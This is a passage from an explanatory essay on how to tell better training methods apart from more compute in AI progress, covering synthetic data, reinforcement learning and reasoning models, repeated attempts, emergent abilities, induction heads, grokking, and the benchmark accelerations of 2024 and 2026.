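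Synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten for training, raises the same accounting problem. Nvidia used a model to rewrite some of the web text in its dataset. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that this helped because models often can't use a fact even after training on it 100 times in the same words, but can if the wording varies. Rewriting takes compute too. Generating a trillion tokens with a 10-billion-parameter model takes at least 2 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 40% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Developers can spread this compute over several models by reusing the text.

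Uncounted compute is unlikely to explain all the measured progress. Anson Ho points out in the Epoch AI review that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid gains.

### Is data a resource or part of the method?

According to MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb an algorithmic improvement. Greenblatt thinks most improvements in pretraining data came from research into which datasets work and from the tedious work of filtering them. A commenter on Byrnes's post would also count synthetic data as algorithmic, since a better algorithm produces it. The commenter's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from games it played against itself.

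How much of Patel and Han's 15-fold joint gain came from a better method depends on whether preparing the data counts as part of the method. If it does, the method improved 15-fold, because training with the 2025 recipe and dataset takes a fifteenth of the compute to reach the same score. If the dataset counts as a resource instead, a fair comparison has to hold it fixed. The method then improved only 3.7-fold, and the rest of the gain came from better data.

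It makes sense to treat the data as part of the method here because most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Someone who knows how to filter the archive can repeat the improvement at little cost. Expert-written answers, and many of the tasks that companies now commission for reinforcement learning, are more like a resource, since a rival with the same training code would still have to buy them. A compute-equivalent gain includes the benefit of these purchases but not their price. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

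Researchers can also include data quality in the scaling law. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) multiplies the data penalty, B/D^b, by Q^(−c), where D is the number of tokens, Q is the share of high-quality examples, and c sets how much quality matters. Doubling Q then has the same effect as multiplying the number of tokens by 2^(c/b), with no change in method. However, the experiments varied quality by corrupting examples, so their results are little help in choosing between two sets of well-written text.

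If good text becomes scarcer than compute, it makes sense to compare methods on a fixed amount of data. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how to get the most from a fixed dataset when compute is unlimited. The usual approaches are to repeat the text more often or use a larger network, but both eventually led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training text too closely and does worse on new text. The best setting for weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, was 30 times the standard one. With this and other tuning, the loss kept falling as the networks grew. Kim and colleagues judge a method by the loss it would approach as the network keeps growing, so a method can rank first even if it needs far more compute than the others.

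## Are reinforcement learning and longer reasoning new methods or more spending?

When a model answers at once, most of the compute used to get its score goes into training. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, so it also uses more compute on every question. Developers teach it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, which adds to the training compute. In a common form, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem several times and a program checks each attempt.

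Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, but the amount grew fast. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

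The second use of compute, generating answers, grows with their length. A model with 70 billion parameters does about two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses about 40 times as much.

Training a model to reason in this way was a new method. Running the same training for ten times as long, or letting the model write four times as much, is more spending on an existing one. The score now depends on three amounts:

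score = F(pretraining compute, reinforcement-learning compute, inference compute).

A fair test of a new method would hold all three fixed, but most public evidence fixes only the quality of the pretrained model.

### Equal pretraining loss, different scores

In December 2026, Kaplan published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models, following OpenAI's example, and compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the figures:

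| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only losses from the same company are comparable. The scores are not quite comparable across companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

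GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points more. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored slightly less (175.8 against 177.4). Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a finished model will be able to do, but not the most.

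These comparisons are good evidence that better pretraining did not produce the gains within each group, but they don't show that a better method did. The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 came from a new kind of training, the compute it used, and the longer answers it produced. Between o1 and o3, reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold, so the extra compute may account for much of the remaining 6.5 points.

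The boundary between pretraining and post-training can also shift. Kaplan warns that if laboratories agreed to limit pretraining, they might move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where it would count as post-training.

OpenAI's published losses also have weaknesses as evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. But OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens contain more text on average, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. This would affect the comparison with GPT-4 but not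 the one between GPT-4o and o3, provided those two share a tokeniser. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. The loss also stayed nearly level only until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since then, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

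### Progress at a fixed perplexity

A few pairs of models can't give a rate of progress. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated one from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov ran each base model, meaning the model as it was before post-training, on web text, computer code and miscellaneous documents, all written too late to have been in any model's training data. The estimate comes from fitting the formula

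index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date,

where the log-perplexity is adjusted for differences between tokenisers. The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

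The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. This range helps separate the two effects because models from the same month had very different perplexities. The kind of text made little difference to the ratio, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI measured loss only on its own code, while recent models train on more code. Using models from only one laboratory changed the ratio more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

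Ivanov separated progress made before the end of pretraining from progress made afterwards. Both parts mix better methods with more spending, so the result can't be read as half method and half spending. The 6.9 points gained after pretraining include better post-training methods, but also more reinforcement-learning compute, longer answers, and post-training on text from stronger models. The rest of the progress came with lower perplexity, which developers achieve through both larger pretraining runs and better pretraining methods.

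Ivanov infers that a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the best closed models, but considers this far from certain. If pretraining were capped, laboratories would have more reason to work on everything else, so progress at fixed perplexity could speed up.

### What the first reasoning models were worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, based on how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. This multiple, the compute-equivalent gain, was roughly ten for early reasoning models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on two sets of mathematics problems. Ho and Berg judged the improvement to be as big as the transformer's, at least on some benchmarks. All three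 tests consist of problems with definite answers, which especially suit the training used for reasoning models, so the gain on other work may be smaller.

The factor of ten compares pretraining compute alone. If reinforcement learning takes 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, including it only lowers the gain from 10 to 9.6. Later models used much more reinforcement learning, so applying the figure to them requires knowing how much compute their developers used for it.

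Inference compute can change the comparison much more. Suppose a developer has a model with 70 billion parameters, trained with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and wants a better score. The developer could train a larger model with ten times the compute. Splitting the increase equally between parameters and data would make the model about 3.2 times as large, and it would use 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. Alternatively, the developer could teach the original model to reason. Suppose it then matches the larger model's score but writes 20,000 tokens per answer, which uses 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP.

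The larger model takes an extra 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while the reasoning model uses about 2.6 × 10^15 more FLOP per answer. Ignoring the small amount of compute used for reinforcement learning, the reasoning model uses less compute in total until each model has given about two billion answers, after which the larger model uses less.

Readers of MIRI's study of catch-up progress disagreed about whether to count reasoning training as algorithmic progress. One commenter thought the study's estimate was too high, partly because later models were more likely to have had reasoning training. Someone replied that this was like complaining that later models were more likely to be transformers, since algorithmic progress means adopting better methods. But they also allowed that reasoning may be different, because inference compute might substitute for training compute and make the comparison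 unfair. Both points are reasonable, so a comparison should treat reasoning training as part of the method and also count the compute it requires for each answer.

### Longer answers and repeated attempts

Laboratories often show the benefit of longer reasoning by plotting scores against inference compute on a logarithmic scale. A rising line on such a chart looks impressive, but a model can also raise its score by brute force, making many attempts at each problem until one is right. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

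1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and nearly 100% in 1,000. Benchmarks mix easier and harder problems, so the model solves progressively harder ones as the number of attempts grows. The average score can therefore rise almost in a straight line over a wide range when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

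Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that OpenAI's chart for o1 doesn't show whether its reasoning is any better than brute force. With brute force, older models from the Llama, Gemma and Pythia families produce S-shaped curves on tests of mathematics and programming, and the middle of an S-curve looks straight, like the trend in OpenAI's chart. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but he finds little evidence of this in OpenAI's data and no way to tell how much better it is.

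The missing evidence is the older model's score with the same inference compute. If 40 short attempts by GPT-4o use as much compute as one long answer by o1, the useful comparison is between those two. Even then, the result depends on whether someone can recognise the correct attempt. A programmer with good tests can discard 39 failures automatically, but a person asking for medical advice has no similar way to check the answers.

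The same problem arises with agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. It doesn't include the cost of each attempt. Suppose one agent has a time horizon of one hour at $2 per attempt, and its successor has a time horizon of four hours at $40. The cost per hour of human work has risen from $2 to $10. If the old agent could have reached two hours at $40 per attempt, the new method doubled the time horizon at that budget and the extra spending produced the other doubling. If the old agent would have remained at one hour, only an agent using the new method can complete longer tasks with the extra money.

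If the cost per hour rose fivefold again with each new agent, it would soon exceed a skilled person's wage. The agent could still do the longest tasks within its time horizon, but hiring a person to do them would be cheaper.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

When researchers can run the training themselves, they can separate the effect of a better method from that of a longer run. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to do this for reinforcement learning. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the S-shaped curve described earlier, which has one number for the ceiling and others for how quickly the score approaches it.

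Some changes raised the ceiling, and the largest reported effect came from using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer. One program generates the model's attempts and another trains the model, and small differences between the probabilities they calculate can disrupt training. More precise arithmetic reduced those differences and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, where 1 would mean solving every problem on every attempt. Three runs of the final method gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

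Other changes mainly saved time. Running the two programs continuously, instead of making one wait for the other, barely changed the ceiling but brought the model close to it much sooner. A count of operations would not include the time saved.

However, whether a change affects the ceiling or the speed depends on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a method called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, because the gains from the separate choices overlapped, as they did with the retro transformer. In the first experiments, an older formula for turning successes and failures into adjustments had lowered the ceiling by a large margin, but within ScaleRL it mainly reduced the exponent that sets the speed, from 2.01 to 1.77. The more precise arithmetic also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter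 model once the other improvements were in place, although it still helped a larger one.

More spending can raise the ceiling too. Raising the limit on the model's reasoning from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The ceiling therefore depends on the base model and the reasoning limit as well as the method. If a laboratory reports a higher ceiling after changing all three, the new method may not be the reason.

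The curves predicted longer runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and the model's scores stayed close to it up to 100,000, but that is only twice the compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that predictions up to twice the compute were very reliable for mathematics and for average scores, and less so for coding and planning. It also reports that an S-curve fits the data almost perfectly, but so does a formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The two formulas can give very different predictions for a hundredfold increase in compute, so the data can't establish how much additional compute would help.

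### New abilities or better odds

A model may score higher on a single attempt after training because it can solve new problems, or because it more reliably finds solutions it could already produce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these by giving models the same number of attempts before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The main mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

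The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Two other trained models initially led by nearly 30% on a difficult mathematics competition, but they also eventually fell behind.

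Training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem but lower its score with many. In an invented example, a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. Its average score with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the average falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A. Reinforcement learning can do this because it strengthens whatever succeeds most often, so a rare approach that works only on B may disappear.

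Lucky guesses could also help a base model when it gets many attempts. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The result also held for programming, where code has to pass a series of tests and guessing rarely works. The base models also already gave reasonable probabilities to the reasoning that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, did not create fundamentally new ways of reasoning, whereas distillation can bring in new ones from a stronger model.

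Pachocki takes a similar view of AI development as a whole, writing that other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. But a technique that only improves a model's odds of success can still be a better method. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time needs 114 attempts to have a 90% chance of solving it at least once. If training raises its success rate to 50%, it needs four. The developer trains the model once and then needs about 96% fewer attempts on every such problem. Users who can't check the answers gain even more, because they couldn't tell which of the 114 attempts was correct.

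Some researchers reply that longer or better training does add abilities. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, with several measures to keep training stable. Its developers reported that the trained model used solution strategies the base model did not have. Khatri and colleagues' own largest run used about six times as much compute, but they tracked the average success rate, which can rise even if the model solves no new problems.

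*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains on the measure that Yue and colleagues used. The researchers first had a model attempt problems many times to find those at or beyond the limit of what it could solve. They gave it guidance from a teacher on those problems, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Models based on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek improved both with one attempt and with 256. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within 256 attempts. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do this, because the teacher supplied information that the base model may not have had.

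The answer also depends on how many attempts a fair test allows. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so no training could add an ability in the strictest sense. They used up to 1,024 attempts because that many is practical to run. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the trained model solves it half the time, the fact that the base model could already produce the solution is a poor guide to what anyone could have done with it.

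## Can more compute alone change how a model solves a task?

More compute can change how a network solves a task internally, even when the method stays the same. Researchers have observed this in small networks, where they can identify the procedure a network has learned and disable parts of it. The evidence for large language models is weaker, and much of the debate about them has concerned sudden jumps in benchmark scores.

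### Sudden jumps and harsh scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but scores jumped when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. LaMDA, a Google model, made a similar jump at about 10^23 FLOP.

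GPT-3 was too small to do better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, but its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the architectural changes they had proposed, after Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. But the scale at which an ability appears also depends on the method. On 14 other tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both were larger and had used more training compute.

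A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers that are entirely right |
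|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from 11% to 60%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper because it can miss a low success rate. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

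When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to two arithmetic tasks by counting how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original scoring. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

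Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six of these tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They doubted that harsh scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer doesn't have several parts. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. When they instead used the probability LaMDA gave each option, its jumps disappeared, though they did not claim that genuine jumps never happen.

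### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each token. The induction head uses this information to find the token that came after the earlier "Mrs" and raises that token's probability.

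To detect induction heads, the researchers gave models a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict a random sequence, so a model can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first. For each head, the researchers measured how much attention went to the token that induction would copy. They also measured how much better models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, to gauge how well the models used earlier text.

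Induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the model's advantage in predicting the 500th token, compared with a token early in the text, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in units of loss and then stayed there. An advantage of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. The learning rate and other training settings were not scheduled to change at that point, so continued training with the same method was enough to produce the new procedure.

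The two changes could still have had a common cause, so the researchers tested this by altering the models. One-layer models cannot normally form induction heads, and they never showed the sudden improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved suddenly too, and deeper models improved earlier. They also removed heads from small trained models and found that, in models built only from attention layers, nearly all the benefit of earlier text came from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models, for which they had only about 15 snapshots from training, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

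The models' mistakes changed as well. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. This mistake would be expected from a copying procedure, but an average score would not show it.

### From memorising to calculating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested it on the rest. The transformer soon answered all the training problems correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the problems it hadn't trained on rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

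The finished network treats numbers as angles. To add a and b, it combines two rotations, and it then rates each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network mainly used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would not separate the correct answer well from wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998, but with k = 35 it gets −0.99. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five components from the network's output raised its loss a lot, and that removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%.

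The researchers could then look for the same five components in earlier snapshots of the network. They measured how well the network did with only those components, and how much worse it did on the training problems without them. Removing the components should make a network that calculates its answers fail, but should hardly affect one that has memorised them.

| Passes through the training data | Performance on unseen problems | Inside the network |
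|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | The network memorises the training answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still poor | The rotation procedure forms and gradually takes over on the training problems |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Rises suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

For about 8,000 passes, the model's learned procedure changed while the loss on both training and unseen problems stayed nearly flat. The sudden improvement came only after the new procedure had formed.

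More training led the network to grok only when the method included weight decay or some similar constraint. With enough training data, there was no delay between improvement on the training problems and improvement on unseen ones.

### Jumps that gentler scoring does not remove

Small transformers often make no visible progress on a task for a long time and then learn it quickly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that during this plateau, attention was already moving towards the pattern the task required. They also found that altering the attention directly changed the length of the plateau.

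*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar jumps in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. The study used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size that started from different random parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one snapshot and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

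The researchers then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the snapshot just after the jump into the one just before it. The earlier model then achieved most of the later model's performance. The researchers had selected the heads by their effect on the answer, so the experiment is better evidence that attention was the obstacle than that these particular heads were essential.

Larger models learned the tasks more reliably and, on average, earlier. Some of the smallest never learned to continue the sequence, while all the runs with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Some procedures are also impossible below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, from 2024, describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers.

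### Can smaller runs predict the change?

An ability may appear at a certain pretraining loss rather than at a certain model size. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters with the same architecture, data and tokeniser. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and two sets of mathematics problems, all the models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold on the two exam benchmarks remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

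*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a much simpler recall task, where most models acquired each ability at about the same loss regardless of size. But such a loss threshold holds only when the method stays the same. For example, GPT-4o and o3 scored very differently at nearly the same loss.

A threshold also doesn't show what the model has learned, because part of a jump on MMLU can come from learning the answer format. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the runs fell into two groups. One scored near zero because the models did not give valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.

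For induction heads, researchers can predict the timing before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens needed is about

e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of texts the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, and C is the length of each text in tokens. The predictions correlated very closely with the observed timing (r = 0.986) for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Small runs can therefore predict when this procedure will appear in a larger model.

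The formula also implies that induction heads depend on more than compute. With texts of 1,024 tokens, it predicts that induction heads will appear after about 46 million tokens if B is 16 and about 410 million if B is 512. Two models of the same size trained on 100 million tokens would have used the same compute, but only the one with a B of 16 would have induction heads.

Predictions from very simple tasks may not carry over to language. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a minimal task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples that time. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, doubling the length raises the number of tokens needed by only 30% and reduces the number of parameter adjustments. The difference may arise because longer natural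 texts contain more repeated phrases.

Training runs with identical settings still differ in when induction emerges. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted these differences by watching for the first of the two attention heads that induction needs. In 30 small transformers, this head typically appeared 975 steps before induction emerged, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

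The warning sign could also give false alarms. Howe created an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful on its own, and trained ten models that had no way to learn induction. The first head still appeared in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early improvement in the model's predictions. Howe notes two obstacles to applying this to the largest models. Most abilities that worry people have no known precursor, and laboratories train each model only once, so they have no comparison runs.

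Some internal features seem to carry over between model sizes. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) compares Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters by measuring how many dimensions their internal activity occupies on each benchmark. Ranking the benchmarks by this measure gives almost the same order at both sizes. This makes small models somewhat useful for studying large ones, but it does not show what procedure a larger model will learn.

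### Different procedures behind the same score

The network that learned modular addition was changing its procedure for thousands of training passes before its score jumped, and all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. So the presence or absence of a jump doesn't show whether a model's procedure changed, and neither does comparing scores at equal compute.

Testing a network on longer problems than it trained on can reveal whether it learned a general method. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits. Models with one layer were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer sums, which showed that they had not learned a general way to add.

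If a network fails on longer sums, its procedure isn't general, but if it succeeds, researchers still have to look inside it to learn which general procedure it uses. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to do this for one small network. They also had to understand the finished procedure before they could trace how it formed, and could not have predicted when the score would jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers still typically work backwards in this way, and that grokking is the most complete demonstration.

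Chance also makes this question harder to answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained larger addition models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, some runs handled 40 digits well and others failed, with few in between. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure based on loss. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped from failure to success.

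Suppose 40% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which would look like an ability that appears only at the larger size. Random variation can also make a new method look better than an old one at equal compute. On tasks like these, researchers need several runs of each method to tell a real improvement from a lucky seed.

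## What caused the accelerations of 2024 and 2026?

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026. Outsiders can see these accelerations but have to infer their causes, because they can't test last year's method with this year's compute.

### The bend of 2024

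Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 that set a record on release and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year afterward.

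Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two standard criteria that penalise the extra flexibility. These favoured two lines by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI drew new random samples from the 17 points, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other. This is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but its size and date are less certain. The 90% interval for the size runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the one for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons also show a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

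The usual explanation for the 2024 acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, but the bend comes five months before OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The whole interval for the bend's date also falls before that release. The mismatch may come from requiring the lines before and after the bend to meet. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models and let them differ in height as well as slope. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6, and the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher on the day o1-mini came out. Extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024, so a fit that allows no jump will tend to put the bend months before the models that caused it.

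Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, although several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and does not allow outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect an acceleration reliably.

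The measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. This fits the view that reasoning training caused the acceleration. Better pretraining is an unlikely cause, at least at OpenAI, because GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss. But it is unknown how much of the speed-up came from the new method because, as Epoch AI points out, developers scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and taught models to write out their reasoning within the same few months.

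### OpenAI's loss begins to fall faster

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

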